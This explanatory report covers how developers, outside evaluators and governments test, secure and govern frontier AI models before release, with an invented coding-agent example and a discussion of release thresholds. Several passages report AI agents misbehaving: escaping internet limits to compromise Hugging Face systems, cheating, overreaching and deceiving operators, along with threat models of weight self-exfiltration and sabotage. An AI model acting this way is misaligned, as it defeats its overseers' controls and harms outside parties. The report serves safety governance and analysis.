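# Testing, Securing and Releasing Early-Stage AI Systems: How Laboratories, Outside Researchers and Governments Share the Work

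## What an early-stage AI system is and how it can do harm before release

An early-stage AI system is one that already works but that its developer has not yet released to the general public. The early stage begins with the first usable version in training and ends with general release, often after a limited preview for selected customers. During this stage, the developer has to guard the system against theft, keep it within its limits, find out what it can do and decide who may use it next. Developers do most of this work themselves, but non-profit evaluators, university groups and government agencies have taken over parts of it, and some systems involve several partners from the start. Much of the evidence comes from frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

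### From first training to general release

A large language model starts out as a long list of numbers with random values. In its first training, called pretraining, a program feeds it vast quantities of text, has it predict the next fragment and adjusts the numbers to reduce its errors. These numbers, called weights, are the whole model apart from a comparatively small amount of software, so anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run it. The developer saves the weights at intervals, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Testers work on one particular checkpoint, and customers may get a later one.

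After its first training, a model continues text fluently but follows instructions badly. To correct this, the developer trains it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, which means setting the model tasks, scoring its attempts and adjusting its weights towards whatever scored well. The developer also trains it to refuse dangerous requests. Measures that stop a model from giving harmful help are called safeguards, and they include trained refusals, filters on questions and answers, and checks on account holders.

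A developer can also keep versions of a model without safeguards alongside the standard one. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced cyberattack abilities. Anthropic kept "helpful-only" snapshots of the model during training and used one in a trial that measured how much it helped people with a virology protocol. Testers would have learned little about the model's abilities if it had refused to answer.

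Developers increasingly train models to work as agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from three US agencies for companies that train or test such systems, defines agents as systems that can interact with an environment, receive information and carry out actions on their own towards a specified goal. An agent typically consists of at least one generative model and "scaffolding" software that gives it tools. The agencies write "SI agents", for "super intelligence", because an executive order of late September 2026 directed them to drop the term "artificial intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains that the new term covers the same technologies for now. Even before anyone puts it to use, an agent in training runs programs and opens files, normally inside a sandbox,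 a computing environment that the developer has closed off from everything else.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff begin to work with the unreleased model. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch, according to Delaney and colleagues. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model on 7 April. Outside testing usually takes place in the same period. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which outside evaluators send requests to a checkpoint through an API, an interface that returns the model's answers while the weights stay with the developer. The testing period can be short. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks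 before its release.

In a limited preview, trusted partners get the model before the general public does. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners in April 2026 and did not then plan to sell it generally, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Developers go on to release most models generally, sometimes in steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. In practice, the stages of development and release overlap. Staff may use one checkpoint while further training produces the next, and some outside researchers now study models during training.

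### Three routes to harm

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes three ways a model can endanger the public before its developer releases it: someone steals it, an employee misuses it, or the model pursues a goal nobody intended.

Theft here mainly means theft of the model's weights. A thief who has them can train the safeguards away, and the developer can do nothing to stop it. METR points out that a developer can stop the risks that come from using a model by withdrawing the public service or ending internal deployment, but stored weights remain worth stealing long after training has ended. Early-stage models are not necessarily easier to steal. Delaney and colleagues think an outsider would find an internally deployed model no easier to take than a public one, and possibly harder. But a thief who steals a model early gains time with a capability that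 nobody outside the developer has had a chance to prepare for.

Misuse before release requires an insider. Delaney and colleagues consider employees and contractors, acting alone or with a foreign government or criminal organisation. These insiders may be able to reach training infrastructure, security controls and a helpful-only version of the model, none of which ordinary customers can access. METR adds the political concern that a handful of people could secretly decide how to use a very powerful system. METR's argument covered only employees, but in a limited preview the possible insiders also include staff of partner organisations, whom the developer neither hired nor supervises.

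The model's own actions are the least familiar route to harm. METR's 2025 list of such actions included sabotaging further AI research, copying the weights off the company's hardware, and winning human supporters by persuasion or coercion. METR acknowledged that these could happen even during training. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA now use the term "SI control incident" for cases in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. Such an incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if no outsider is harmed. An unauthorised payment or an unauthorised movement of a machine would qualify, even if no hacking was involved. If an agent obeys instructions that an attacker planted in a text it reads, the agencies regard the action as instructed, which puts it closer to misuse.

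Some of this harm could build up slowly. A model that helps with AI research may prepare training data or write training code for its successor, and Delaney and colleagues warn that corruption in that data or code could compound over several generations of models and be hard to detect. They do not cover ordinary incompetence, such as faulty code from a model that was not capable enough for the task. The distinction matters less to anyone who has to contain an early-stage coding agent, because losing a database does the same damage whether the agent deleted it by mistake or in pursuit of a strange goal.

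Other authors group the risks similarly. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses the categories of misuse, misalignment and security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth, social effects such as addiction to AI, which mostly require many users and so arise mainly after release.

### Does the danger begin with release?

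METR argued in January 2025 that powerful AI can be dangerous before release, because merely possessing it or using it in-house can endanger people who never bought it. Carmakers crash-test cars and toy makers check for choking hazards before sale, which is the right time because the main risk from those products falls on the customer. METR thought powerful AI was closer to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society requires strict security long before any product exists. It recommended that developers forecast capabilities before training, secure the weights before building still more powerful models, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal deployment at the latest, and tell the public how they make these decisions. It still considered tests before release likely necessary, but insufficient.

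However, if risk grows with the number of people who can reach a model, most of it begins on the day of release. Even a large developer employs only thousands of people, while a popular service has many millions of users, some of whom will want to do harm. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay that on the whole favours early release, notes a similar objection, that public deployment may reduce the risks from misaligned models and concentrated power but increase the risk of catastrophic misuse by more. METR itself accepted that a framework centred on testing before release would make sense if most of the risk came from malicious end-users or mass adoption.

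The objection relies on the number of people with access, which measures the risk from only one of the three routes to harm. One intruder can steal a system, and an agent can break out of its sandbox without a malicious user. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026): "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." The few people with internal access can also use the system in more powerful ways than outside users can, and fewer outsiders are watching. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that outsiders cannot tell whether companies assess internal systems as thoroughly as the ones they sell, so companies may discover a weakness only after something has failed.

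When METR made its case, its argument about models acting on their own rested on reasoning about what might happen. By the autumn of 2026, there were actual cases. In the most notable, according to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI models under internal test got around limits on their internet access and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR had meanwhile examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its May 2026 report documented 44 incidents of agents cheating, overreaching or deceiving their operators, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. That count combines trivial and serious incidents and does not show how often they occur. But the Hugging Face break-in alone shows that a model can harm outsiders before it is released.

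The objection still holds for misuse by the general public, where a check before release comes at the right time. How much that check covers will depend on how many powerful models are released to the public, and the evidence on this is mixed. Delaney and colleagues report that the internal-only period has become shorter since GPT-4, but they also expect companies to hesitate before selling models that speed up AI research, for fear of helping competitors. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. Others pointed to commercial pressure to release them. Twenty opinions are weak evidence for a forecast, but if those who expect companies to keep the models internal are right,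 a test that a company runs only before release will never be run on these models.

### The parties

The developer trains the model, usually holds the weights and runs most of the tests, so others depend on it for access. University groups and non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research test models from outside the company and, more recently, from inside it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which give these evaluators access to checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems as each assessment requires. Brundage and colleagues would go further and build up a profession of private auditors, partly so that the public need not rely on companies to assess themselves, and partly because governments may lack the expertise and agility to do everything themselves.

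Public testing bodies evaluate models for governments, largely under voluntary agreements with developers. Regulators can impose duties on developers. For example, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Executive Order 14409 singles out models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold.

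The two best-known testing bodies both date from November 2023. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, arose under President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would remain in NIST and serve as industry's main government contact for testing (NIST, 2025). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that its job stayed more or less the same. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026)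 reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its allocation was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally.

### An invented example

This example is invented and continues in later sections. A company, a university group and a public laboratory jointly prepare a coding agent. Its model has one trillion parameters, or weights. The company trains the model on its own computers and holds the only copy of the weights. At two bytes per weight, the copy takes up about two terabytes, which fits on one portable drive.

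The university group writes programming tasks for the further training and designs some of the tests. It accesses checkpoints through an API, and several doctoral students have accounts. The public laboratory maintains decades of old simulation code for flood forecasting and wants to use the agent to modernise it. Part of that code must not leave the laboratory's network, so the laboratory has asked to run the model on its own machines, which would require a second copy of the weights. The company has not yet answered.

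Things can go wrong before the agent has any customers. A thief could try to steal the agent from the company's storage or, if the company agrees to the request, from the laboratory. A student or contractor with access to a checkpoint that does not yet refuse anything could have it write an attack program. The agent, while working on one of the university's tasks, could also find that the quickest way to pass the test is through a network connection that someone at the company forgot to close.

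## Who is responsible for what before release

The partners preparing the coding agent have to decide who may stop its training, who reports an accident and whether the public laboratory gets its own copy of the weights. The law settles only some of these questions. No U.S. federal statute requires a developer to test a frontier model or ask permission before releasing it. A U.S. developer's duties come from a few state laws, from European Union law if it sells in Europe, and from its own contracts and public promises.

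### How to find out which duties apply

Statutes, contracts, executive orders and voluntary accords differ in whom they bind. A statute binds everyone who meets its definitions, and a court can fine those who break it. A contract binds only the parties to it. An executive order instructs the president's own agencies. Executive Order 14409, for example, directs agencies to protect government systems and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A voluntary accord creates no legal duty by itself, although a law or a contract can later give it force.

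Which statutes apply to a developer depends on how much computation went into training, how much the company earns, where it offers the model and what the company is about to do with the model. California and New York regulate models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The EU threshold is 10^25. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with one trillion parameters passes the EU threshold after about 1.7 trillion tokens and the state threshold after about 17 trillion. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the estimate counts only those.

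Suppose the company in the example is based in California, earns $800 million a year and trained its model on 20 trillion tokens. Training took about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the model exceeds both thresholds. Neither the university nor the laboratory trained a model that large, so these statutes put no duties on them.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Its third section gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' advanced cyber abilities and a voluntary arrangement with developers. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA build the test in consultation with White House officials and NIST. The director of the NSA uses the result to determine which models count as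 "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The order does not make entirely clear whether the director decides on the threshold, on individual models or on both.

Under the voluntary arrangement, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days, on agreed terms for confidentiality, security and intellectual property, and work with officials to choose trusted partners. The 30-day period ends when the model is released to those partners, which may be well before general release. If a developer planned to release a model to trusted partners on 1 June and generally on 1 September, government access could begin on 2 May.

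The order adds that the section does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. A developer can therefore decline the whole procedure without breaking any rule. The clause only stops officials from using the section to justify a licence, so Congress or a state could still create one.

The order also tells the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers, under laws that already apply to everyone. The main statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intent or knowledge, so it fits an employee who misuses a checkpoint better than an agent that breaks out on its own.

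The administration finished the voluntary framework at the start of August. An official confirmed this to reporters on 3 August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported a day later that the White House did not plan to publish the text and that nothing in the order requires it to. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

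Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September for details of the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". By early November the administration had declined to release key documents, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The White House had still not published the framework.

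Outsiders therefore depend on people who attended the briefings. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to fall outside it, although the order itself does not exempt them. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible instead of early checkpoints, and a mix of officials would review them, with no single agency in charge. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added that the framework had no public standard for reporting incidents, and that Axios' sources still did not know how a company should approach the government or who would see the company's model.

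If these accounts are right, the federal review comes at the end of the early stage, when a company's staff may already have used the model for months. A review of launch-ready models would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was still testing its models internally when it happened.

#### Does the NSA check its own work?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider has both the authority and the expertise to catch errors. The director's formal power is less concentrated than that, because the Treasury and CISA share the work on the benchmark and the director must consult several other officials before making a determination. There is also a case for keeping the cyber test secret, since publishing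 it would let developers train their models for it and show attackers which skills worry the government most. Because participation is voluntary, a developer whose model the NSA wrongly designates can withdraw.

None of this deals with the opposite error, in which the benchmark misses a dangerous ability. The model then does not count as covered, the government has no reason to ask for access, and nobody outside can discover that the test failed. The officials the director consults all serve the same administration, and most are not there to check test methods.

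The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would keep the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for government use. The Federation accepts that this would take extra time and money. A more serious weakness is that the defence department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres and already pays them. They would therefore be less independent of the agency whose work they were checking than of the developers. They could still find technical mistakes, which nobody outside the government can do now.

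NIST's testing centre, CAISSI, has no permanent leader or published research, which leaves it poorly placed to check the NSA, though it might seem a more natural choice. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports as voluntary. It contains four commitments, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out:

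- Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical threats, and has controls to ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. (Alignment means how far a model pursues the goals its developer intended.)
- An internal team checks that these controls work and has problems corrected.
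- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal and external reviewers and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The words "during training" matter for early-stage systems, because the federal framework reportedly starts only when a model is nearly ready to launch.

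The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors will start up to a month before the companies have to settle the standards for the controls under audit, so a first audit might do little more than describe what each company does.

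The accord also names no common auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard notes in *US AI accord*. One signatory could pay for a month of tests inside the company and another for a document review, and both would meet the December deadline. The companies promise to meet regularly and develop standards, which could reduce such differences. But the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

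The accord is not legally binding, as its critics say. It sets no penalty, and according to IANS it says only that "over time, it may make sense" to turn its steps into laws or regulations. But companies may have other reasons to keep their word. According to a source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the separate testing framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and the same motive probably applies here. Public dates also make a failure easy to notice. However, the motive lasts only as long as the government cares about the promise, and outsiders can see whether a company hired an auditor far more easily than whether the auditor had access to anything important.

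Other laws can give a promise legal force. Consumer-protection law prohibits companies from deceiving their customers, so a company that claims to have audited controls but has none takes a legal risk. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state can fine those that do not. If a signatory copied its accord commitments into its framework, the state could enforce them. Companies are not required to do this, and their lawyers may well advise against it.

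### What state law requires

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. The framework must also cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

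The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of several listed ways, including expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

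Each company chooses its own thresholds, because the act sets no minimum level of safety for models, and nobody has to approve the framework. The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. By the time it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is about 0.125% of annual revenue for the company in the example.

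A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The doctoral students who test checkpoints through the API therefore do not trigger the report. The laboratory probably would trigger it by using the agent to modernise flood-forecasting code that it relies on, even though no other customer had access. A short trial on discarded code to see how well the agent works would arguably still count as evaluation. The company ought to settle whether the laboratory's planned use counts as deployment before it answers the laboratory's request.

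The duty to report incidents has a similar limitation. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that entered another company's servers and injured nobody might or might not fit that description. The same event would be a control incident under the joint US guidance described in the previous section, but that guidance is not law.

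New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, with the same computation and revenue thresholds. It covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Its deadlines are tighter than California's, and developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours. Large developers deal with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

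Illinois's law, SB 315, requires safety audits, which the other two states leave largely to the developer, according to Crowell & Moring's survey of state legislation. California's act only requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors. In October 2026, according to the same survey, the state enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would combine internal risk management, corporate governance and third-party evaluation at the federal level.

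### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU AI Act applies to any company, wherever it is based, that places a general-purpose model on the European market. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", meaning that its failures or misuse could harm the public across the Union. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Because developers reserve computing power in advance, they may have to do this long before training ends.

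A provider of such a model must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect the model and the machines that hold it, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaching them since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company in the example, 3 per cent would be $24 million, many times the maximum for a single violation in California.

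The act applies less clearly to models used only internally. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Under its preamble, a company's own model also does not count as on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that kept a model in-house for AI research could therefore avoid most of these duties. A developer that intends to sell the model in Europe must start assessing risks before release, because the assessment has to cover risks that arise from development as well as from use.

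The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a provider can meet its legal duties. A signatory to the safety and security chapter writes a framework, evaluates the model at set points during development and sends the Commission's AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market, though some delay is allowed. The chapter also sets deadlines that define "without undue delay". A first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The listed breaches include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out. Neither has to cause an injury to be reportable, so a signatory could have to report an event to the AI Office that it need not report to California. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole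 code, and xAI signed only this chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show that it complies in some other way.

As of autumn 2026, the United Kingdom had no statute aimed at frontier models, although the government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful ones. UK AISI tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot stop a release. Ordinary British law still applies before release, including data protection law when a company trains on personal information and the Computer Misuse Act when someone uses a model to break into a system.

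### Systems that several partners build

These laws generally hold one company responsible, which suits a developer that does everything itself. In California, the duties fall on whoever trained the model or began to train it. In the example, that is clearly the company, although the university wrote some of the training tasks. It would be much less clear who had the duties if a company and a public laboratory had pooled their computers for a single training run.

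Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, when a consortium has a model built and places it on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator. It may instead be the consortium as a whole, and the Commission decides case by case. Someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used for the original. For the model in the example, that would be about 4 × 10^25 operations. The laboratory could adapt the agent to its flood code with far less computation.

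The closest American precedent for such partnerships is the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that brings together national laboratories, companies and universities to use AI in science. The executive order that launched it in November 2025 directed the department to set policies on intellectual property ownership and licensing, trade secrets, and security standards and vetting for outside collaborators. The order suggests cooperative research agreements, the standard contracts between federal laboratories and companies, as one option. The federal law on those contracts covers inventions and confidential data, but Congress wrote it decades before model weights had any value. Neither the law nor the order settles who may halt a training run or who must report an agent that escapes containment, so partners have to write those terms themselves.

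In the example, the company owns the original weights because it made them, and it can license them to the laboratory. Ownership is harder to settle if the laboratory trains the agent further on its restricted code, because the adapted weights may reproduce parts of that code. The company would not want these weights to leave its control, and the laboratory could not let them leave its network. The simplest solution is to agree in advance that neither side may copy the adapted weights without the other's consent, and that the laboratory will delete them when the project ends.

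Partners that can halt work should have the right to do so. Only the company can stop training or close the API, and only the laboratory can disconnect a copy on its own machines. The university can do neither, but its students may be the first to see the agent do something strange, so the contract should also let any partner demand an immediate pause and require the company to give written reasons before it restarts. A partner might abuse this power to delay the project over a trivial fault. Limiting each pause to, say, three working days unless the company agrees to extend it would reduce the delay.

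The company has the statutory duty to report incidents, but it relies on its partners to tell it about them quickly. New York's deadline is 72 hours, so a student who waits until the next monthly meeting to mention an incident could cause the company to miss it. Both partners should have to inform the company of an incident within 24 hours, whether or not they think it meets a legal definition. The company then decides which authorities to tell. A public laboratory may also have to inform its own ministry or department, and no contract should prevent that.

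The university group still has a conflict of interest because it designs some of the tests for an agent it helps train. It can still run useful tests because it knows the tasks well, but the company should hire another evaluator for any assessment it presents as independent. The company did not sign the White House accord and has no deadline for doing so.

The table shows who does what work on the coding agent. "Law" marks a duty under a statute, "contract" marks a term the partners should write down, and "voluntary" marks a step a party may decline.

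| Task | Developer: the company | Outside evaluator: the university group, or a second evaluator where stated | Government: the public laboratory and agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out which laws apply | Adds up training computation and revenue; notifies the European Commission if it plans to sell in the EU (law) | Tells the company where its staff work and what they train (contract) | The laboratory lists the rules that govern its restricted code (contract) |
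| Set release criteria | Publishes a safety framework and follows it (law) | Comments before the tests begin (contract) | The laboratory states what the agent must do safely on its code (contract) |
| Protect the weights | Guards the original and decides on a second copy (law and contract) | Guards its accounts and access keys (contract) | The laboratory guards any copy on its machines (contract) |
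| Contain the agent | Closes the sandbox and monitors it (contract) | Checks its own tasks for open network connections (contract) | The laboratory isolates the machines that run the agent (contract) |
| Measure capabilities | Tests for catastrophic risk as its framework requires (law) | Designs and runs coding tests; a second evaluator makes the independent assessment (contract) | The NSA runs its classified cyber test if the company takes part (voluntary) |
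| Test safeguards and conduct | Runs its own tests and corrects faults (law, where its framework requires this) | Reports unexpected behaviour; the second evaluator repeats the most important tests (contract) | The laboratory tries the agent on discarded code first (contract) |
| Halt work | Stops training or closes the API; gives reasons before restarting (contract) | May demand a pause (contract) | The laboratory may disconnect its copy and demand a pause (contract) |
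| Report an incident | Reports within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, if the event meets the legal definition (law) | Tells the company within 24 hours (contract) | The laboratory tells the company within 24 hours (contract); state offices receive the company's report (law) |
| Decide on wider access | Decides, and publishes a report no later than deployment (law) | Publishes its findings after an agreed review (contract) | No agency has to approve the release; federal officials may see the model first (voluntary) |

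## Setting the release criteria before the tests begin

Under California's law, each large developer chooses for itself the capability levels at which its safety framework calls for protections. To choose them well, a developer describes how someone could cause serious harm with the model and works out which ability that person lacks today. It then picks a test that would show whether the model supplies this ability and sets a threshold, which is the test result at which protections become necessary. Finally, the developer writes down which protections the threshold calls for and who decides whether the model has reached it.

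### From a threat to a threshold

The company preparing the coding agent could start with a scenario in which a criminal gang tries to extort a water utility. The gang has money, a few ordinary programmers and some stolen passwords. It cannot stop the pumps, because the control software has no publicly known flaw that would let it in, and it cannot recruit the rare people who find new ones. It would need a way to find and exploit an unknown flaw without an expert. Most coding benchmarks would be a poor test for this threat because they measure general programming skill, which the gang already has.

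A better test gives the agent ten programs of the same kind on isolated machines, each with a serious flaw that became public only after the agent's training data ended. The testers use a helpful-only checkpoint. The company sets the threshold at working attacks on two of the ten. It judges two to be the right number because one success might be luck with an easy flaw, and an agent that managed five would have been useful to the gang long before it reached that score. If the company writes this reasoning down, outsiders can dispute it.

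The company then decides what happens if the agent reaches the threshold of two. The laboratory will not get its own copy of the weights until its storage meets the standard the company applies to its own storage. Students will lose access to checkpoints that do not refuse any requests, and nobody outside the company will use the agent for real work until filters against attack requests are running. The head of security, or a named deputy when she is away, decides whether the agent has reached the threshold, and the sales department has no vote. An unclear result counts as reaching it.

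Only some risks need thresholds. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a Chinese-led international group, recommends setting them in advance where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It prioritizes prompt response for frequent harms that spread quickly, and sustained monitoring for slow ones. In its April 2025 framework revision, OpenAI decided to track a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The risk that an agent occasionally deletes the wrong file doesn't meet several of these conditions, so it belongs to ordinary quality control.

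### Why the criteria come first

Once the results are in, the people deciding whether to launch know which interpretation would allow it. Suppose the agent succeeds on three programs. Someone at the company notices that two of them were unrealistically easy, which would leave one real success and put the agent below the threshold. They may well be right, but nobody would have looked for that fault if the agent had succeeded on only one program. When a company closely examines only the unwelcome results, its errors all favour release, even if everyone involved is honest.

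Vague wording causes the same trouble. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own framework required at the High level for cyber ability. OpenAI replied, Fortune (2026) reports, that these safeguards were necessary only if high cyber ability was combined with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over extended periods), which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report that accompanied the model. OpenAI may have meant this all along, but outsiders could not tell, because the clarification was published alongside the model. Such ambiguity now has legal consequences too, since California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework.

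Setting the criteria first is also practical, because filters, secure storage and monitoring take weeks or months to build. A developer that starts building them only after a test shows that its model is dangerous will have that model on its computers before the safeguards are ready.

Criteria fixed in advance can be wrong, because attackers change their methods and a test may turn out to have a defect. A developer can revise its criteria between models and publish the reasons. If it finds a defect in a test after running it, it can repair the test, run it again and report both results.

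### Levels at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in an early comparison of three developers' policies, found that all three set conditions for halting development or deployment if protections proved inadequate. The developers typically planned tests during training, before deployment and afterwards. The current frameworks differ more in where they place the thresholds and in what happens when a model reaches them.

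OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to such harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. The Critical rule matters more for early-stage systems because it applies even if the company never sells the model.

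Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known kinds of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it significantly helps more capable groups, such as a team with expert backing, to create novel weapons whose damage could go far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19. A model can guide a beginner through published methods and still add little to what a team of specialists knows. A finding that Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched in September 2026, fell short of CB-2 would therefore not show whether it needed protection against amateurs. Testers can gather evidence about CB-1 by having beginners attempt a laboratory procedure with and without the model, but for CB-2, experts must judge whether the model contributes anything they could not have worked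 out themselves.

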